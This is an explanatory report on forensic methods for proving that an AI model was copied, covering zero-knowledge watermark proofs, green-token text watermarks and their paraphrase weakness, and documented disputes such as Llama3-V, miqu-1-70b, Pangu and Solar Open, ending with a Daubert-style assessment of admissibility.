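A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. An owner could use one to convince a court that a model responds to the owner's triggers while keeping them secret.

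Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built such a proof for a watermark in a classifier's internal activity. The public inputs are the suspect model's weights and the permitted error rate. The secret inputs are the trigger pictures, the watermark's bits, the layer that contains them and a table of numbers for extracting them. The owner proves that it has correctly done the following calculation:

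1. Run the trigger pictures through the network as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the layer's activity and use the secret table to convert it into bits.
3. Compare these bits with the watermark and confirm that the error rate is low enough.

For a small CIFAR-10 network and a 32-bit watermark, the owner needed about 32 seconds to set up the system and 11 seconds to make the proof. Anyone could then check it in about a millisecond. The proof takes up 128 bytes, and the owner has to make it only once, however many people check it.

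The proof needs the suspect model's weights, so an owner can't use it while the host offers only a query service. It might be useful later if a court made the host hand over the weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests that the same building blocks could work for large language models. Sheybani and colleagues tested the building blocks on two small image classifiers, with the mark in the first hidden layer.

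Their proof also assumes that the owner follows the protocol. A dishonest accuser could choose any pictures and any table, read off the 32 bits an innocent model produces, and claim those bits as the watermark. The error rate would be zero and the proof would be valid. To rule this out, the proof would also have to show that the secret inputs match a commitment made before the suspect model existed.

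Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, include a commitment of this kind. Their method applies to watermarks in generated text, so it doesn't need access to the model. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the service chooses green ones slightly more often. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a text of $n$ tokens with $g$ green ones gets the score

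$$z=\frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.25$, an ordinary text of 2,000 tokens should contain about 500 green tokens. A count of 600 gives a score of 5.2, which would occur by chance less than once in a million texts.

Normally, a court would need the secret key to check the count of green tokens, and anyone who learned the key could remove the watermark by replacing those tokens. With PVMark, the owner publishes a commitment to the key and later proves that the count is correct for that key without revealing it. The court can then calculate the score from the count. For 2,000 tokens, setting up and generating the proof took about 30 seconds with the green-token watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text, a more complicated scheme. Checking the proof took less than two seconds.

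Duan and colleagues suggest using this method to show that somebody is running a stolen model. But the service adds these watermarks while selecting tokens, so a thief who has the weights can run the model without them. The method seems better suited to catching a host that secretly forwards its customers' questions to the owner's service, since the replies would then carry the watermark.

Neither proof shows that the suspect service produced the disputed output. An accuser could generate a watermarked text with its own model and attribute it to the host, so the judge must collect the replies itself. The host might also recognise the judge's account and answer it with a different model. The judge can reduce this risk by using ordinary customer accounts. Eliminating it would require the host to cooperate by committing to its weights and proving that it used them for every reply, which would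 take much more computation.

### What an accused host can ask for

An innocent host whose model is newer than the accuser's can't win by comparing dates, so it needs other ways to challenge the evidence.

The judge can ask for fresh triggers. For a fingerprint, the judge can generate another set from the accuser's registered model. For planted answers, the accuser could commit to each trigger separately, so that the judge could draw half of them at random for the first test and keep the rest sealed for a retest. Fresh triggers work well against hand-picked evidence, but less well if the two models really resemble each other.

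The host can also ask to see the controls. It needs to know which independent models the judge used, how they scored and when the judge set the threshold. It should be able to propose others, especially models trained on similar data. The judge has to keep the controls secret until the accuser has committed to its triggers, or the accuser could design triggers that avoid flagging those models. After disclosing the controls, the judge may need new ones for the next case.

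Replicating the test is harder because services change and hosts can block known triggers. A host that wants to clear its name can deposit a copy of its model with the judge, as Szyller and colleagues' procedure allows. Another expert can then repeat the test even after the triggers become public. Szyller and colleagues compare the deposited model with the service only on the trigger set, but comparing them on ordinary inputs too would make it harder for the host to deposit a different model. For a chatbot, the judge will need the system prompt and the sampling settings as well. A deposit also lets the judge compare the model's weights with those of the claimant's model, which detects modified copies far more reliably than queries do.

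Finally, the host can offer its *training records*. In *proof-of-learning*, a developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, along with the data used between them, and a judge repeats the steps to check that they lead to the final model. Liu and colleagues reject it as a way for owners to prove their claims, partly because it fails if the thief makes even small changes to the model. That weakness matters less to an accused host, which only has to explain the origin of its own model.

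A thief could still produce a convincing training record by spending as much as the original training cost, and researchers have found cheaper ways to forge one. Even a genuine record may not show whether the host trained its model on outputs from the owner's model. It identifies the training examples, but a label looks the same whether a person or the owner's model supplied it.

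## What has settled actual disputes, and what would a court ask of such a test?

Most of the best-documented disputes over copied models ended with an admission by one side. Technical evidence led to some of these admissions, but most of that evidence came from weights and files that anyone could download.

| Dispute | Behaviour seen from outside | Read from weights or files | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
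| Llama3-V, 2024 | same mistakes on unpublished material | structure, configuration file | apology and withdrawal |
| miqu-1-70b, 2024 | strong benchmark scores | a prompt format like Mistral's | owner confirmed a leak |
| Pangu Pro MoE, 2025 | none | attention weights, a copyright notice | denial, no agreed answer |
| Solar Open 100B, 2026 | none | normalisation weights | accuser apologised |
| Douyin v. Yiruike, 2025 | a similar effect in a rival's app | architecture and parameters | court judgment |

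### Mistakes on ancient bamboo

In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a language model that also accepts images. They said it could be trained for under $500 and would perform about as well as GPT-4V, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. A GitHub user then posted a long thread on its similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup ModelBest.

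The most telling similarity involved the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts written on bamboo strips. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist and ModelBest's chief scientist, said his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. Yet Llama3-V could read them too, and SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes him as saying that "even the error examples are the same".

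This is close to an ideal fingerprint, because two competent models have no common reason to misread a character in the same way. Because the data were private, the two teams are also unlikely to have trained on the same examples. But the shared mistakes alone can't show that anyone copied weights, because a developer with photographs of the slips could have trained a new model on MiniCPM's readings.

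The downloadable files helped to close this gap. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM. A reposted article on BestHub adds that the MiniCPM weights ran under Llama3-V's code after the variables were renamed, and that adding a little noise to those weights gave a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. A repost is a weak source, but if it is right, copied weights are the most likely explanation, because a network trained from fresh random weights on MiniCPM's outputs would be unlikely to match MiniCPM's behaviour so closely.

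Two of the developers apologised within days. They conceded that their architecture was "very similar", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. The director of the Stanford AI Laboratory condemned the plagiarism, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). By then the team had taken the model down. Liu Zhiyuan considered the plagiarism "relatively confirmed", based on both the evidence and the team's reactions. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but the reactions would be hard to rely on in court because people also delete things when they are embarrassed or under attack.

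### An owner who recognised its own model

The miqu-1-70b case needed no test. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model under this name to Hugging Face, a public repository. The upload described a prompt format like the one used by the French company Mistral, and the model did unusually well on benchmarks. Some users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, in a version he called "quantised (and watermarked)". In the statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak, so his statement doesn't show that watermarking identified the source. A separate mark for each customer could have done so, but so could a record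 of who had received which file.

Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2. A good test for descendants of Llama 2 should therefore also have matched miqu. Meta would have been right to call miqu a derived model, even though Meta was not the victim of the leak.

### A correlation of 0.927

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. The alleged method was *upcycling*, in which a developer converts an ordinary network into a mixture of experts and continues training it.

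HonestAGI sent no queries. Its test is the one that appears as PDF in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, where it found nearly all related pairs. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, describe it as follows. In each layer $l$, the tester takes one of the four matrices that make up the attention mechanism and calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of its weights. This gives one number per layer. The score for two models $A$ and $B$ is the correlation between their sequences,

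$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big((\sigma_1^A,\dots,\sigma_L^A),\,(\sigma_1^B,\dots,\sigma_L^B)\big),$$

averaged over the four kinds of matrix. If the models have different numbers of layers, the tester stretches the shorter sequence by interpolation.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues considered this extraordinary because most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

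A score of 0.927 looks much less extraordinary in a larger set of comparisons. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculated the same measure for 27 pairs of models from different developers. The highest score was 0.956, between Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek model. Five pairs scored above 0.927, so a threshold at that level would have flagged 19% of them, but the pairs involve only eight models, too few to give a precise false positive rate.

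Known copies scored much higher in the same experiments, at 0.997 or more. This doesn't clear Huawei either, because those copies had undergone fairly light further training, whereas Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. A score of 0.927 might plausibly come from either a heavily retrained copy or an unrelated model.

The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team as copyright holder (Zhang, 2025). The line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code, but reusing open-source code is common and is little evidence that Huawei copied the weights.

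Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge a day after it appeared. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed the model independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Someone deleted the accusation from GitHub, but the deletion doesn't show where the weights came from.

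### The similarity that every model shares

Six months later, a similar accusation collapsed in three days. South Korea was funding five teams to develop language models from scratch, and one of them, Upstage, had released Solar Open 100B. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That would have broken the programme's rules.

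Ko's main evidence was the models' *LayerNorm* weights, which scale the numbers passing between parts of a network. He compared them using *cosine similarity*, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and found values of up to 0.99:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

Cosine similarity can be misleading here because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987 because both are close to (1, 1, 1), even though one rises where the other falls. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −1.

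Sionic AI itself repeated the comparison this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The repeated comparison included INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an independent model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Relation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | derived | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | independent | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | independent | 0.02 |

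Phi's cosine similarity to each of the other two models also reached about 0.99, so a single comparison with an unrelated model would have exposed the error before the accusation was made public. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

Upstage had meanwhile responded on January 2 by presenting its training logs and checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) to about 70 people from industry and government and to an online audience. Digital Today reports that the company also compared *tokenizers*, the components that split text into tokens. Solar's tokenizer has 196,000 entries, of which only about 80,000 (41%) also occur in GLM's. A company can replace a tokenizer, so this comparison was weaker evidence than the training records.

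Ko apologised the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. He said he had gone public before verifying the claim further because the model was a matter of national interest. He also accepted the criticism that cosine similarity alone can't show that two models share weights, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. The training records seem to have helped Upstage because they documented where the weights came from, which a black-box test could not have done.

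### Account logs and mistaken names

If someone copies a model by collecting its answers, the owner may have account logs. These can show that an account sent a million questions, but not what its holder did with the replies. A test of the suspect model may show that it learned the behavior of the owner's model without showing who collected the answers. DAWN connects the two kinds of evidence by recording which altered answers went to which account.

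People also accuse a company when its chatbot, asked who made it, names a competitor. This is weak evidence because a chatbot can easily pick up the name innocently. The web contains many conversations in which chatbots introduce themselves, and a model trained on them may repeat an introduction. The name may also come from the system prompt. If a host ran another model with Qwen2.5's default prompt, which names Qwen, that model could falsely identify itself as Qwen.

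Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of models derived from a company's model sometimes identify themselves by that company's name, and that 10% of independent models do too. A suspect model's use of the name would then multiply the odds of copying by only four. Giving the host's own name is also weak evidence against copying, because a guilty host can remove the company's name with one line of instructions.

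The model identifier that exposed Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was better evidence because it came from a request sent by Cursor's software, not from text generated by a language model.

### A Chinese judgment about parameters

Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, won a case over a copied model in March 2025. The model turns photos and videos into animated characters in real time. Yiruike, the company behind the camera app B612, later launched a similar effect, and Douyin sued. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found them highly identical, according to the National Law Review.

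The court upheld the earlier judgment against Yiruike under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law and held that copyright law did not protect the model (China IP Law Update, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*). In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court included a dispute over model weights in a list of typical cases (China IP Law Update, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*). It publishes typical cases to make lower courts' decisions more consistent.

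MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that the finding against Yiruike concerned the model's architecture and parameters, neither of which a tester can read through an ordinary query service. Real-time effects often run on the user's phone, and if B612's did, the model may have been inside the app for anyone to extract. So although the case shows that an owner can win a dispute over copied parameters, it is not a clear precedent for deciding ownership from queries. None of the other four disputes is known to have led to a judgment.

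### What an American judge would ask

US federal courts use Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applies the five *Daubert* factors to watermarks in AI-generated text. The last column of the table applies the same factors to black-box ownership tests, using the evidence in the preceding sections.

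| *Daubert* factor | Text watermarks | Black-box ownership tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | pass | yes, on models of known origin |
| Peer review and publication | pass | varies between tests |
| Known error rate | fail | sometimes calculable, often dependent on the chosen control models |
| Controlling standards | fail | each scheme has its own rules and thresholds |
| General acceptance | in research only | researchers still disagree about which tests work |

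These factors apply in US federal courts. Civil-law countries and some US states use different tests, though any court is likely to care how often a method is wrong. Tamim and Khan note that American courts accepted bite-mark comparison and hair microscopy for decades before anyone validated them properly, and that wrongful convictions followed.

An expert would have to give an error rate for the particular test before the court, not just a detection rate averaged over a benchmark. If the test uses planted answers with truly random labels, the expert can calculate the chance that an innocent model would match them. For a fingerprint, the other side will ask which innocent models the expert tried and whether any resembled the defendant's. HonestAGI and Sionic AI would both have had trouble answering that question.

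### Watermarks that vanish when someone rewords the text

Tamim and Khan also ran an experiment on KGW and Unigram, two schemes that make a model favour "green" tokens, and on an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. For each scheme they generated 30 marked texts and had a small Qwen model paraphrase them repeatedly. They kept 846 paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
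|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any change | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic score out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

Tamim and Khan devised the forensic score, which awards up to five points on each of 12 criteria, such as robustness and documentation. Unigram scored 40 points, just enough for the label "conditionally forensic ready", although its detector missed 83% of the marked texts. They took this as a warning that a points system can hide a fatal weakness, which seems right, since good documentation can't compensate for a detector that rarely works.

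The paraphrasing results are less certain than they look because all 100 KGW paraphrases came from nine original texts, the only ones the detector recognised. It recognised only five originals for Unigram and six for SynthID-Text.

The texts were also only 50 tokens long, which probably explains many of the misses. KGW and Unigram detect a watermark only if the text scores at least 4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 50-token text usually contains about 12 or 13 green tokens, and detection requires 25, about twice as many. For a 2,000-token text, detection requires 578, only 16% more than the usual 500.

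Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases a text and shows the court that the detector no longer flags it. This would be less damaging than they suggest, because it proves only that the detector can miss AI-generated text. The prosecution relies on a positive result for the original text, so the relevant error is a false positive. KGW and Unigram produced no false positives, while SynthID-Text wrongly flagged 5.4% of the unmarked texts, including a standard typing exercise.

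### How much of this applies to a test of a model?

The misses on short texts don't apply directly to suspect models, because a court can ask a model for more answers but has only the one text of a disputed essay. Extra answers can make up for a weak signal in each one, provided they are independent evidence.

Paraphrasing does carry over, but the host has to do it before the judge collects the replies, so it would have to reword every customer's answers for as long as it feared a test. This is quite feasible with a second model. Paraphrasing defeats many planted answers, though not PROSE's sentence patterns.

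The sensitivity of verdicts to the threshold is a more serious concern. When Tamim and Khan moved SynthID-Text's threshold by 10% in either direction, 93.6% of its verdicts changed. Some ownership tests have a similarly narrow margin. In Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, some copies gave only one more expected answer than the best-scoring independent models. An expert who chose the threshold after seeing such results would be hard to believe.

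Results are also harder to repeat on a live service. Tamim and Khan reran their experiments with the same random seed and got byte-identical results, because they controlled the models. An outside tester can't fix the random seed of somebody else's chatbot, and the host may update the model between tests. Results will vary even if the model doesn't change. If a model matches on 71% of all possible triggers and two experts each test it with 100 fresh ones, their results will differ by more than about 13 percentage points roughly one time in 20. The first expert should therefore state in advance how large a difference would count as a failure to replicate.

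The court will also want an unbroken record of the test. Tamim and Khan use a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that divides digital forensics into four phases. For an ownership test, these could work as follows:

1. **Collection:** The tester saves the exact prompts, the account and settings used, the time of each request and the complete replies.
2. **Examination:** A rule fixed beforehand turns each reply into a match or a miss.
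3. **Analysis:** The tester compares the number of matches with the threshold and calculates the error rate.
4. **Reporting:** The report includes every run, even those that failed or that the tester abandoned.

Tamim and Khan computed a cryptographic hash of their data at each stage, which lets others check whether a file has changed since. But a hash can't reveal a run that the tester never saved, so the court also needs a list of planned tests that the tester deposited before sending the first query.
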